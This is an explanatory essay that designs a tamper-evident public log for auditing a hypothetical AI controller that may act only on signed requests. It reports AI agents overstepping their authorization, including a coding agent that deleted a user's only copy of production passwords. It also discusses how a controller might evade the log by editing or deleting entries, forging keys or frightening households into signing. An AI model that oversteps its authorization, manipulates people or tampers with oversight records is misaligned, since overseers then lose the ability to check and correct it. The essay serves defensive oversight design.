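# Transparency logs for detecting uninvited intervention by a central AI controller

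## A controller that acts only on request, and why it would keep a public log

A transparency log is a public list that can be added to but not shortened or rewritten without detection. Since 2013 the web has used such logs to record certificates, the digital documents that let a browser check which website it has reached. A similar log could in principle record the actions of a central AI controller, a single AI system that is able to act in everyone's affairs but may do so only when asked. No such controller exists, though writers on advanced AI have imagined several similar systems. People living under such a controller would need a way to check whether it had acted only when asked, which would be hard because a system that holds back leaves very little evidence.

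In an example town, one controller can switch any household's electricity, work its door locks and adjust its medical devices. A household's power, locks and devices make up its domain, the things it makes decisions about. When household A wants its front door open for a visitor at noon, it sends a request, which is a signed statement authorizing this one action within stated limits and times. The controller then sends a command to the actuator, the device that carries it out, which here is the lock. Any change the controller makes in a household's domain is an intervention, and an intervention is uninvited if no valid, earlier request covers it. The town's log has one entry for each intervention. Of the eight entries so far, numbered 0 to 7, seven match a request. Entry 5 records that the controller cut the power to household B, which had not requested it.

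Household B knows that its lights went out, but not whether a storm, a blown fuse or the controller was responsible. Its neighbors may not know about the outage at all. Anyone who reads entry 5 can find out the cause. However, a controller that breaks the rule might not log the breach. The web faced the same problem, since a dishonest certificate issuer does not want to list its own misdeeds, and addressed it by making browsers reject any certificate that lacks proof of logging.

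### Earlier ideas of a power that leaves people alone

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) sketches the Sysop Scenario, in which a benevolent superintelligence becomes "one underlying operating system for the Solar System". There were two reasons to prefer one system over many. If every advanced AI founded a separate community on its own terms, one of them would eventually be an aggressor. And if defenses turned out to be stronger than weapons, outsiders could not stop a community from torturing its own members.

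In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggested that the Sysop's interface "might turn transparent" for a person who disliked the appearance of interference. Such a person could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but if they began making it into a laser pointed at a neighbor's home, the interface would block this with an "illegal operation" error. He admitted that this sounds like a child's fantasy, and meant it only to show that a controller with unlimited power need not meddle.

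The Sysop's interface is "transparent" in that residents stop noticing it, which is almost the opposite of the sense in "transparency log", where a system's actions are made visible. The Sysop also acts without being asked. It steps in when someone tries to create and abuse another sentient being, and Yudkowsky expected it to keep a presence even on an Earth that people had set aside for living without such technology. The Sysop is therefore a precursor to the request rule, not an example of it. The scenario also gives residents no way to check on the Sysop, so they depend on its goals being good.

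Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) gives a superintelligence the narrower job of preventing invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the rise of rival superintelligences, and leaves ordinary murders to national authorities. This system would also act without being asked. Neyman wants the major powers to be able to verify how its makers trained it, so that they can rule out a back door. A log would add evidence about what the system did after training. One variant of the proposal divides the work among several systems, so that one decides on an action, another checks it against the mandate and another carries it out. The town needs a similar division between its controller and its actuators.

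Other writers have tried to define what it means to leave someone alone. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), uses "boundary" for an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. Examples include a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and the firewall around a local network. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Chris Lakin proposed that much of a person's safety may consist of keeping such boundaries intact. An advantage of this idea is that nobody has to work out the person's preferences first.

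In the comments on Lakin's post, David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, defined "piercing" a boundary. His definition uses a simplified causal model of a person, in which the outside world affects that person only through the usual channels, such as the senses. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model's predictions worse relative to those of the best model that lets influences cross anywhere. Encasing an occupied house in concrete would probably count, because in the simplified model people can walk to nearby streets, but withholding a cure would not. Davidad conceded that advertising is a weak point, since some of it may do psychological harm through ordinary channels.

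This work comes closest to a request rule in its treatment of consent. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumor. A guardian that protected skin without exception would stop the surgeon. People therefore need a way to permit a crossing, which davidad, following Critch, calls a boundary protocol, though davidad did not see how to fill in the mathematics. A signed request is a crude boundary protocol. It can do without the mathematics because the town draws its boundaries by convention, according to whose meter or lock it is. One commenter on the dialogue similarly recommended building systems around the boundaries that the law already protects, since property and municipal borders depend on culture and custom anyway.

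A commenter on the compilation raised a serious objection to treating boundaries as a full account of safety. An AI could automate the whole economy, wait until humanity can no longer run things unaided, and then stop maintaining the machines. People would die, although the AI had crossed no boundary. The same objection applies to the town's controller. If it ignored every request from household B, it would commit no uninvited intervention, and a log of interventions would not reveal the neglect.

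A different objection applies even to a controller that never breaks the rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if no agent has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not the agent uses it. On that view, a perfectly behaved superintelligence still dominates people unless they can effectively contest what it does. Rost adds that to contest an interference, people must be able to tell that it is arbitrary, which is hard when the governor's reasoning is far beyond theirs. The request rule doesn't reduce the controller's power, but it makes arbitrary interference much easier to recognize, because Household B can know that it signed no request without following the controller's reasoning.

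### Hashes and signatures

A log that people can check without trusting its keeper depends on two pieces of cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the function that certificate logs use, gives 256 bits whether the input is a single entry or a million. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Since there are more possible inputs than hashes, some inputs must share a hash, but finding two that do should take more computation than anyone has. If household B keeps the hash of entry 5 and somebody later edits the entry to name household C, B can compute the hash again and see that it no longer matches. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* explains that a log can also hash its hashes together until one value summarizes every entry. All of this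 depends on the assumption that nobody, including the town's controller, can find two inputs with the same hash.

A hash can reveal that a text has changed, but a digital signature is needed to show who wrote it. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may hold. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from that private key and belongs to exactly that message. Household A signs its requests, so if the controller changed "unlock at noon" to "unlock all day", the signature would no longer be valid. The log also signs its summary hash. Laurie points out that this one signature covers everything in the log, and that if the log misbehaves, what it has signed is evidence of the misbehavior. A signature cannot show that the right person used the key,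 so a thief with household A's private key could make requests that pass every test.

### DigiNotar and the origin of Certificate Transparency

Misuse of genuine keys led the web to adopt public logs. A browser that connects to a bank must check that the public key it receives belongs to the bank. Certificate authorities, which are companies that browsers trust, vouch for this by signing a certificate that ties a domain name (a web address, unrelated to a household's domain) to a key. According to Laurie, an engineer at Google, browsers trusted several hundred authorities, and any one of them could vouch for any name on the web.

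An intruder first breached the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on June 17, 2011, according to *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the case. The intruder reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on July 1 and issued the first rogue certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed the breach on July 19, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed at least one certificate, valid for any Google subdomain, which somebody posted publicly on August 28. An attacker had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses among the victims, 95% of them in Iran, and considered that number a very rough guide to how many people the attack had reached.

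The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates and could not say whether there were more. DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers that the intruder had taken over, and the intruder had deleted or altered records there. The absence of a suspicious entry therefore proved nothing, although finding one was still a clue. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists the company's failure to report the attack at once as the first of three major issues. If a controller kept a private log on its own machines, the town would have the same problem as Fox-IT's investigators, and a worse one, because the party under suspicion would not need to break in to change the records.

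Laurie and others at Google looked at several remedies. A website could announce in advance which certificates are right for it, but a site that lost its key would then be unreachable until the announcement expired. "Notaries" could scan the web and tell a browser whether they had seen a certificate before, but an unfamiliar certificate might only mean that the site had just renewed. Laurie repeatedly objected that these schemes added another party that everyone had to trust. Certificate Transparency, the system that Google chose, also adds a party, the log, but anyone can check the log's conduct and prove any misconduct to others. The log records certificates without checking whether they are legitimate. Domain owners search it for certificates they never ordered, and browsers create pressure to log certificates by refusing any that lack proof of logging.

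Google launched the first log in March 2013. Browsers could not require every site's certificates to be logged at once without breaking much of the web, so enforcement came in stages, and Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* dates Chrome's general requirement to certificates issued after April 30, 2018. By then the logs had shown that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates and that Symantec, a large American authority, had wrongly issued thousands. Browsers stopped trusting both. The logs "do not themselves prevent misissue", as Laurie put it in a draft of the technical standard, but they let the people named in a bad certificate find out about it.

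### From certificates to interventions

The roles in this system carry over to the town as follows.

| On the web | In the town | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Controller | Has the power to act wrongly in someone else's name or home |
| Certificate | Intervention | Appears as an entry in the log |
| Owner of a domain name | Holder of a domain, such as household B | Knows what it asked for, and so can spot an entry that should not be there |
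| Browser | Actuator, such as the breaker on B's power supply | Refuses whatever comes without proof of logging |
| Monitor | Monitor | Reads the log on behalf of others and looks for such entries |

Monitors exist because few people will read a log themselves. According to the Certificate Transparency project, the owner of a domain name can subscribe to a monitor and receive a notice whenever a certificate for that name appears. Household B could subscribe to notices about its power supply in the same way.

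The analogy with certificate logs depends most on the match between browser and actuator, which is also its weakest part. A certificate does nothing until a browser accepts it, and the browser usually comes from a different company than the certificate, so an outside party can ask for proof of logging before any harm begins. An intervention by the controller may take effect at once. If the controller can open household B's breaker directly, the power is off before anyone has read the log, and a person on a ventilator cannot wait for a monitor's notice. The town would have to build a pause for this check into the breaker itself and make sure that the controller could not cut the supply any other way.

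The web also has remedies that the town lacks. An authority can revoke a bad certificate, but nothing can undo the hours that B spent without power. When browsers stopped trusting Symantec, websites could buy certificates elsewhere, but a town with a single controller has no alternative. Even on the web, cutting off an authority can cause serious disruption. The Dutch government relied on DigiNotar too, and Laurie recounts that when browsers cut the company off, people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically.

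Nobody appears to have proposed a public log for a request-only controller. Rost found no established literature even on a bounded governing role for a superintelligence. The design combines parts that engineers built for other purposes, some from the web and some from recent work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests recording agents' decisions in an append-only ledger so overseers can trace a harm to the decision behind it. *Right to History* (2026) applies certificate-style logs to what agents do on a computer's operating system, and reports that nobody had done this before.

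*Agent Authenticator* (2026) is closer to the town's case. Whenever an agent uses a credential to make a call, a separate component has to sign the call, and it records which agent did what, to which target and under which person's mandate. It also records the calls it refuses. At intervals it registers a summary of its records with an outside transparency service. An administrator can switch the component off, but this leaves a gap that others can prove. The design is weaker for actions that need no credential, such as edits to local files, because only the agent's own software reports them. The town has the same weakness wherever the controller can reach a wire without going through a breaker that checks its commands.

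These agents act for particular people or firms, and none has power over a whole town, but the same standard of proof may apply to the controller. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that an audit can support a claim about an agent's conduct only if the records cover that conduct, tie each authorization to the exact details of the action, and give evidence that no record is missing or altered. The argument is formal, and its authors have not yet tested the method. If household B had agreed to a power cut on Tuesday for repairs, the requirement for exact details would prevent the controller from citing that agreement for a cut on Wednesday.

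## What makes an intervention uninvited, and what a log entry must say

A reader of the town's log needs a test that gives the same answer no matter who runs it. An intervention *e* counts as invited if there is a request *r* that meets five conditions:

1. The holder of the affected domain signed *r*.
2. The holder made *r* before *e* happened.
3. *e* happened within the period that *r* allows.
4. The holder had not withdrawn *r* by then.
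5. *r* covers the action and its arguments, which are the details that determine its effect, such as which door to open and for how long.

As a formula, with ∃r for "there is a request r", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ∈ for "lies within":

Invited(e) ⇔ ∃r : signer(r) = holder(e) ∧ made(r) < time(e) ∧ time(e) ∈ period(r) ∧ ¬withdrawn(r, time(e)) ∧ (action(e), arguments(e)) ∈ scope(r)

An intervention is uninvited if no such request exists. Suppose entry 2 records that the controller unlocked household A's front door at 12:00 for two minutes. At 9:15, A had signed a request to unlock the front door once, between 11:55 and 12:10, for at most two minutes, and A never withdrew it, so all five conditions hold. If the controller had also unlocked the back door, that would fail the fifth condition, even though A wanted the visitor to get in. Entry 5 records a power cut at household B. No request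 exists for it, so it was uninvited, whatever the controller's reason.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar predicate to measure how often AI coding agents exceed a harmless request. They call an action overeager if it falls outside what the user's prompt authorizes, "explicitly or implicitly", and either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as a folder of access keys. Implicit authorization leaves the agent to guess what is allowed. In one scenario, the user asks Claude Code to tidy a messy folder, and it deletes every file, including the only copy of a set of production passwords. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it did so in 17.1% of them when that passage was removed. Qu and colleagues regard the explicit passage as a flaw in a test, because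 an agent can follow the text without working out the boundaries itself. The same result gives the town a good reason to insist on explicit requests.

Their predicate also covers snooping, which the town's definition of an intervention leaves out. A controller that read household B's heart monitor without changing anything would not have intervened. The town could count such reads, but the log would become much longer.

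Checking the second and fourth conditions requires knowing when things happened. A date written on the request proves little, since the controller could later pressure B into signing a backdated one. The town therefore needs a register of requests and withdrawals, kept by someone other than the controller, that records when each item arrives. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes something similar. It treats authorization as a state that changes over time and records each grant, narrowing, withdrawal and expiry, so that an auditor can reconstruct what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

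The first condition depends on a list of which signing key belongs to which household. If the controller could edit that list, it could add its own key under B's name and sign invitations as B.

### Three verdicts and an unapproved email

Every intervention either passes or fails the test, but a reader can judge only from records, some of which may be missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim about an agent auditable if the required records can be obtained and four things are settled before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" doesn't qualify because it specifies none of these. In the town, an auditable claim would be "every intervention in March was invited under version 1 of the five-condition test, judging by the log and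 the register of requests".

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on such a claim. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each one conformed. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. Support is much harder to establish than contradiction, mainly because some actions may have no entry.

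The framework's teaching example is an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March, and requires each to fall within a grant that a signed-in person approved beforehand. The grant must name the recipient and contain the hash of the attachment. Three separate systems keep the records: the agent logs what it sent, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries.

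One email passes. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, and the recipient and hash match. Another email went to a press address after someone clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The agent logged the confirmation, but the server has no record of a grant for this recipient and attachment. A confirmation is not a grant, so this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. For a third email, the server's log was lost when the firm moved its storage. A grant may have existed, but no record of it survives, so the verdict is undecidable.

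The confirmation carries so little weight because the agent wrote it. A person might have approved the email in March, or nobody might have. If only the agent records approvals, its log can look identical in both cases, so no sound rule can return "supported" from that log. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of recommended practice for the internet, similarly forbids an agent from treating a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization. A note by the controller that "household B said yes" would be equally weak evidence.

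The lost server log matters for entry 5 because the absence of a request counts against the controller only if the register is complete for the whole period in which B could have made one. The town can make the case easier to judge by requiring every entry to identify its request in the register. Entry 5 would then break the logging rule just by leaving that field blank, and the controller would have to produce a request.

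### Tying each action to a signed mandate

The auditor in the email case matches actions to grants after the fact, while *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) runs a similar test before each action. Mandato is a proxy, a program between an AI agent and its tools, that checks every call against a mandate that the responsible person has signed. Racioppi modeled the mandate on the contract of the same name in Italian civil law so that lawyers would recognize it.

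A mandate identifies the person and the agent, and sets a period of validity, conditions such as the time of day, and rules for passing authority on to other agents. It also lists grants. Each grant names one tool, limits its argument values, and may set a quota, such as a maximum total payment. The grant also specifies whether a matching call should run automatically, wait for a person to confirm it, or be refused. The proxy refuses any call that no grant covers, including calls under an expired mandate or one whose signature it cannot verify. Its log records the decision, the mandate behind it and the result of each check, so a reader can see how the proxy reached the decision.

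Argument limits can take only a few forms, such as an exact value, a list of allowed values or a numerical range, so the check is mechanical and doesn't involve an AI model. The town should want a mechanical check too, because a controller that interpreted the requests made to it could treat almost anything as an invitation.

Mandato also handles late withdrawals sensibly. Under the five conditions, a withdrawal registered one second before noon makes the noon unlocking uninvited, even if the door has not yet received the withdrawal. Mandato's proxy refuses to act if its list of withdrawals is older than a set limit. A withdrawn mandate can still work for a short time, and the town would have to decide whether to excuse actions taken in that time.

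Racioppi is still building the system and has published no measurements. He also admits that constraints of this kind "bound *authority*, not *judgment*", so even the finished system could permit a bad action.

### Hard cases

**Standing requests.** Rather than sign a request every time the heating switches on, a household can sign one for the whole winter that allows any temperature between 18 and 21 degrees. The test still works, because a reader can check each log entry against that range. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* likewise accepts one approval for a batch of documents if its scope is definite. But a request to "do whatever saves money" would cover nearly every action, so the test would flag almost nothing as uninvited. The register should therefore reject requests whose scope a machine cannot check.

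Even definite rules may protect people less than expected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some decided on each action individually, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The people with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who decided individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they mostly said yes. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

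This complicates the obvious remedy of having the controller ask more often. Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, an agent that stops to ask, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. But in the town, each "yes" would become a signed request, and the action would count as invited under the test. A controller could therefore constantly propose things nobody had thought of wanting and still have no uninvited entries in its log.

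**Manipulation.** Suppose the controller frightens household A into signing over control of its locks with a false story about burglars. The signature is genuine and all five conditions hold. Rules about requests generally don't cover this case. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) defines a user's intent by the content of the request, because software cannot observe a mental state, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists what the approver understood among the things no record can settle. The town could at least preserve the evidence by keeping a record like the type Kuehlewind and Birkholz include for prompts, approvals and refusals. It would show that the controller had started the conversation about burglars. A court could then compare the story with the facts, which the log could not do by itself.

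**Emergencies.** Gas leaks into household C while everyone is asleep, and the controller shuts the valve. If C did not request this, the intervention is uninvited, even if C welcomes it. C could have signed a standing request to close the valve whenever the gas detector's reading passes a certain level. A reader of the log can check whether that condition was met, provided the controller cannot tamper with the detector.

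If C signed nothing beforehand, it can approve the action afterwards. Racioppi allows a person to ratify an action that the proxy had refused or held for confirmation, by adding a new signed record without changing the old one. The town could extend this to actions that have already taken effect. The valve closure would remain uninvited, because the approval came too late for the second condition, but the new record would show that C accepted it. Neither the original record nor the new one would prove that there had been any gas. Allowing later approval seems better than adding an emergency exception to the test, since the controller would usually be the one declaring the emergency.

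Household A asks the controller to shut off A's water for a repair, but the same valve supplies household B. Under the town's definition, closing the valve also intervenes in B's domain, where A's signature cannot satisfy the first condition. The controller therefore needs a request from B and a separate log entry for B. A reader can catch the omission with a map of which actuators serve which households. Less direct effects are harder to classify. If A's heat pump runs all night at A's request and the noise keeps B awake, the town has to decide by convention whether B's quiet belongs to B's domain.

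Requested actions can also combine to cause harm that nobody requested. If five hundred households each ask the controller to charge their cars at six, the local transformer could fail and cause a blackout, even though every log entry records an invited action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 primary sources and names limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in the field. Mandato's quotas cap the total under a single mandate, but Racioppi leaves open what happens when mandates from different organizations conflict.

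**Harmful inaction.** The register reveals some neglect that the log does not show, because it contains household B's signed requests even when the log has no matching entries. If B never made a request, neither record has an entry for B, and a controller that detects smoke in B's kitchen and does nothing has still followed the rule.

Some devices make it hard to tell inaction from action. A medical pump might stop unless the controller renews its instruction every minute, so the controller could change something in B's domain by not sending the renewal. The simplest solution is to build such devices to keep their last setting. Otherwise, the town should count a missed renewal as an intervention, and the pump itself would have to report it.

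### An entry that the neighbors cannot read

The five conditions require each entry to include the household, the time, the device, the action with its arguments, and the request. The arguments are easy to leave out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that a later version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires logs to record the action requested but not, for example, the recipient of an email. An entry that read "unlock door" without identifying the door would be useless for checking the fifth condition.

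It also helps to record both what the household authorized and what the controller then did. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes two records. The first contains a hash of the exact request that was authorized, made before anything is sent, and the second contains a hash of the request actually sent. If the hashes differ, the request changed after it was authorized.

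If a public log included all this detail, the whole town could see when household A is out and which medical devices B uses. Valsorda describes a milder version of this problem in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*. His keyserver is a website where people look up the encryption key that belongs to an email address. He put every address and key into a public log so that the operator could not secretly hand out a false key, but this also published every user's email address.

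Hashing the addresses would not have hidden them, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches in the log. This would be even easier in the town, where a neighbor could hash a few thousand street addresses in under a second.

Valsorda used a verifiable random function, or VRF, instead. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, describe it as a hash with a secret key and a public key. Only the holder of the secret key can compute the hash of an input, but the holder can issue a proof that lets anyone with the public key check it. People without the secret key or a proof cannot distinguish the hash from random characters, so they cannot guess inputs and test them on their own computers.

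Each entry in the keyserver's log consists of the VRF hash of an email address followed by a SHA-256 hash of the encryption key. To check on the operator, a user asks the server for the VRF hash of their own address, verifies the proof, and searches the log for every entry that begins with that hash. The server also supplies a list of every key it has published for that address. If the log contains a key hash that matches no key on the list, the user knows something is wrong.

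The town would need several changes to this design. The keyserver computes the VRF hash of any address for anyone who asks, which is acceptable for a public directory. In the town, household B should have to sign its query, because otherwise a neighbor could ask for B's hash.

The second hash needs to change as well. Encryption keys are too long and random to guess, but a circuit breaker allows only a few actions, and a neighbor could hash them all to find the match. A hash commitment prevents this. The log's keeper combines the details with a long random value, called the opening, and publishes only the hash of the two together. Nobody can guess the details without the opening or substitute different ones later. McMillion and Linker (2026) specify commitments of this kind in *Key Transparency Protocol*, a draft standard for logs of encryption keys. They recommend making it possible to delete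 each opening permanently, so that an operator can comply with privacy law without altering the log.

In the keyserver, all entries for one address begin with the same VRF hash, so a stranger can see that they belong together, though not whose they are. A neighbor who saw B's windows go dark just as an entry appeared could then pick out every other entry about B. McMillion and Linker avoid this by adding a version number to the name in the VRF's input, so that each entry has a different hash. Their log can also prove to users that no later version exists. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2025) states that users can find their own entries without downloading the whole log, which Valsorda's users still have to do.

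With these changes, an entry in the town's log would look like this:

| Part | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tag (public) | VRF hash of the household's name and a running number | Lets the household find the entry |
| Commitment (public) | Hash of the opening and all the details below | Fixes the details without publishing them |
| Time and actuator (hidden) | When the controller acted, and through which device | Conditions 2 to 4 |
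| Action and arguments (hidden) | For example, "power off, whole house, no end time" | Condition 5 |
| Request (hidden) | Its number in the register, or "none" | Leads to the signature for condition 1 |
| Command (hidden) | Hash of the command the controller sent | Shows whether the command matched the entry |

The log's keeper has to hold the VRF key, because only the key's holder can compute a tag. If each household held its own key, nobody could have tagged entry 5 without B's help, and B did not know the power cut was coming. The keeper can therefore always tell whose entry is whose. Households lose little privacy to the controller this way, because it carried out the actions anyway.

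A dishonest keeper could try to create a key that gives household B two valid tags, then show B one and file the power cut under the other. Some VRFs prevent this only if the key was generated honestly. Goldberg and colleagues forbid using those VRFs where the key's maker might cheat, and also specify a type based on elliptic curves that guarantees a single output for each input even if the maker does cheat. The keeper could also file the power cut under another household's tag. In the keyserver, the program that looks up a key checks that the VRF hash belongs to the right address. Before cutting the power, the breaker on B's supply would likewise have to check that the tag belongs to B, and also that the running number is the next in sequence.

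B also needs the opening, since without it B could see that an entry exists but not what the controller did. Valsorda warns that a server that has lost the original data looks the same as one withholding something incriminating. The breaker could require the opening before it acts and pass a copy to B.

Some information still leaks. Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that publishing an entry reveals that something happened at a certain time, even if the entry contains only a hash. The town could publish entries in hourly batches to blur the timing, but then B would have to wait longer to learn why the lights went out. When B finds entry 5, it can publish the opening and the VRF proof for that entry alone. Anyone can then recompute both hashes and confirm that the controller cut B's power and cited no request, while B's other entries stay private.

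## A history that can only grow: Merkle trees and signed checkpoints

Household B can show entry 5 to its neighbors only if the entry is still in the log and unaltered. The controller would have good reason to alter it. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) points out that a log's operator may benefit from adding a record one day and removing it the next. We assume the worst case for the town, in which the controller keeps the log and holds the key that signs it.

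Signing each entry separately would not be enough. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) is a draft standard for organizations that store signed records, such as receipts of AI agents' actions. It notes that every record can pass its own check while the collection as a whole proves nothing, because the organization can delete a record and a reader cannot tell an honest archive from an edited one.

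Certificate logs solve this problem by using a Merkle tree to compute their summary hash, called the root. Anyone who holds the root can check a single entry without downloading the others. They can also check that a longer list still begins with all the entries of a shorter one.

### Building the tree

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling build the tree from two rules in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. In the formulas below, H is the hash function, ‖ joins strings end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1.

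Leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

Node hash = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The keeper of the town's log applies the first rule to each of the eight entries, which gives the leaf hashes L0 to L7. The keeper then applies the second rule to neighboring pairs of leaf hashes, then to pairs of the results, until one hash remains, the root R8.

```
                      R8
             __________|__________
            |                     |
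           N03                   N47
         ___|___               ___|___
        |       |             |       |
       N01     N23           N45     N67
       / \     / \           / \     / \
      L0 L1   L2 L3         L4 L5   L6 L7
```

The digits in a node's name are the first and last entries below it. N45, for example, is H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5), and N47 covers entries 4 to 7.

The number of entries need not be a power of two. The log splits any list of more than one entry at the largest power of two smaller than its length and builds a tree from each part in the same way. When the town's log had six entries, it split after the first four, so the root was R6 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N45). The number of entries therefore determines the shape of the tree. The six-entry and eight-entry trees both contain N03 and N45, so a short proof can connect the two trees.

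The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent a reader from confusing an entry with a node. Without them, R8 would be the hash of the 64-byte string N03 ‖ N47. A log with that string as its only entry would have the same root, so the keeper could present one meaningless entry in place of the real eight. With the prefixes, the one-entry log has the root H(0x00 ‖ N03 ‖ N47), which differs from R8. Laurie and colleagues require the prefixes to rule out such second preimages, which are different inputs with the same hash as a given input.

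### Proving that entry 5 is in the log

Suppose household C holds R8, and household B gives it a copy of entry 5. C also needs an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: L4, N67 and N03. It computes the following:

1. L5 = H(0x00 ‖ entry 5)
2. N45 = H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)
3. N47 = H(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67)
4. R8 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N47)

If the last result equals the R8 that C already had, the entry is in the log. The proof also confirms the entry's position, because the position determines whether C places each supplied hash on the left or the right. The position here is 5, which is 101 in binary. C reads the digits from right to left, placing the supplied hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0, so L4 goes on the left, N67 on the right and N03 on the left. Trees whose size is not a power of two need a small additional rule.

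The controller could try to pass off a false entry 5 by supplying three different hashes. But step 4 has to produce R8, and the only known input that does so is N03 and N47. N47 likewise determines N45 and N67, and so on down to the entry itself. A false entry could pass only if the controller had found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash.

A proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂(*n*) hashes, so each doubling of the log adds just one hash. With SHA-256, each hash takes up 32 bytes. A proof therefore needs about 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million entries and 30 hashes (960 bytes) for a billion. *Right to History* reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 agent actions, which corresponds to 14 hashes.

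### Trying to change entry 5

An inclusion proof applies to only one root, and the root changes whenever the log grows. Household C therefore also needs to know that the log with root R8 extends the log with root R6. A consistency proof shows this with three hashes, N03, N45 and N67. C first checks that H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N45) equals R6. It then combines N45 with N67 to get N47, and N03 with N47 to get R8. The same N03 and N45 lead to both roots, so the first six entries are the same in both logs. Laurie and colleagues say a consistency proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂(*n*) hashes, rounded up, plus one. For a million entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

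Suppose the controller signs the six-entry root, R6, and C keeps a copy. The controller then replaces entry 5 with a version that cites a request. The new entry has a different leaf hash, so N45, N47 and R8 change to N45′, N47′ and R8′. When C asks for a consistency proof from R6 to R8′, the controller has to send hashes that reproduce both roots. Only the original N03 and N45 reproduce R6, so the proof fails if the controller sends N45′. If it sends the original N45, the proof fails whatever third hash it adds, because R8′ was computed from N45′.

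The controller could instead keep signing the honest R8 and change only its stored copy of entry 5. C's consistency check would then pass, but the altered entry would have no valid inclusion proof. Anyone who downloaded all eight entries and rebuilt the tree would also get a root other than R8.

Deleting the entry is also detectable. If the controller removes entry 5 and closes the gap, entry 6 moves into its place and N45 changes as it did after the edit. The controller could also cut the log back to five entries and start again from there. C would then see that the log had shrunk or, once it had grown back, that it failed the consistency check.

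All of these checks depend on C having R6. If C's latest root covered only entries 0 to 4, the controller could drop entry 5 and every later check would still succeed. The controller could also drop entries 6 and 7 undetected until someone outside obtains a root that covers them. Mih formally prohibits organizations that rely on outside witnesses from presenting entries after the last witnessed checkpoint as stronger than entries in an unwitnessed log.

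### What a checkpoint contains

C should not have to take anyone's word for where R6 came from, so the keeper publishes each root in a signed checkpoint. The specification *Transparency Log Checkpoints* sets out a format short enough to read by eye. The town's current checkpoint would have these lines:

| Line | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | town.example/interventions | Identifies the log |
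| Size | 8 | Gives the number of entries, and so the shape of the tree |
| Root hash | R8, written as 44 characters of text | Fixes the content and order of all eight entries |
| Signature, after a blank line | A dash, the signer's name and the encoded signature | Lets anyone confirm who signed the three lines above |

The format allows extra lines after the root hash but discourages them, because monitors cannot audit what they contain. According to *sigstore-types 0.2.0*, a code library for the software-signing project Sigstore, the encoded signature begins with a four-byte key identifier, which helps a reader choose the right public key when there are several signatures. Readers must ignore signatures they do not recognize, so outside parties can add cosignatures without disrupting readers.

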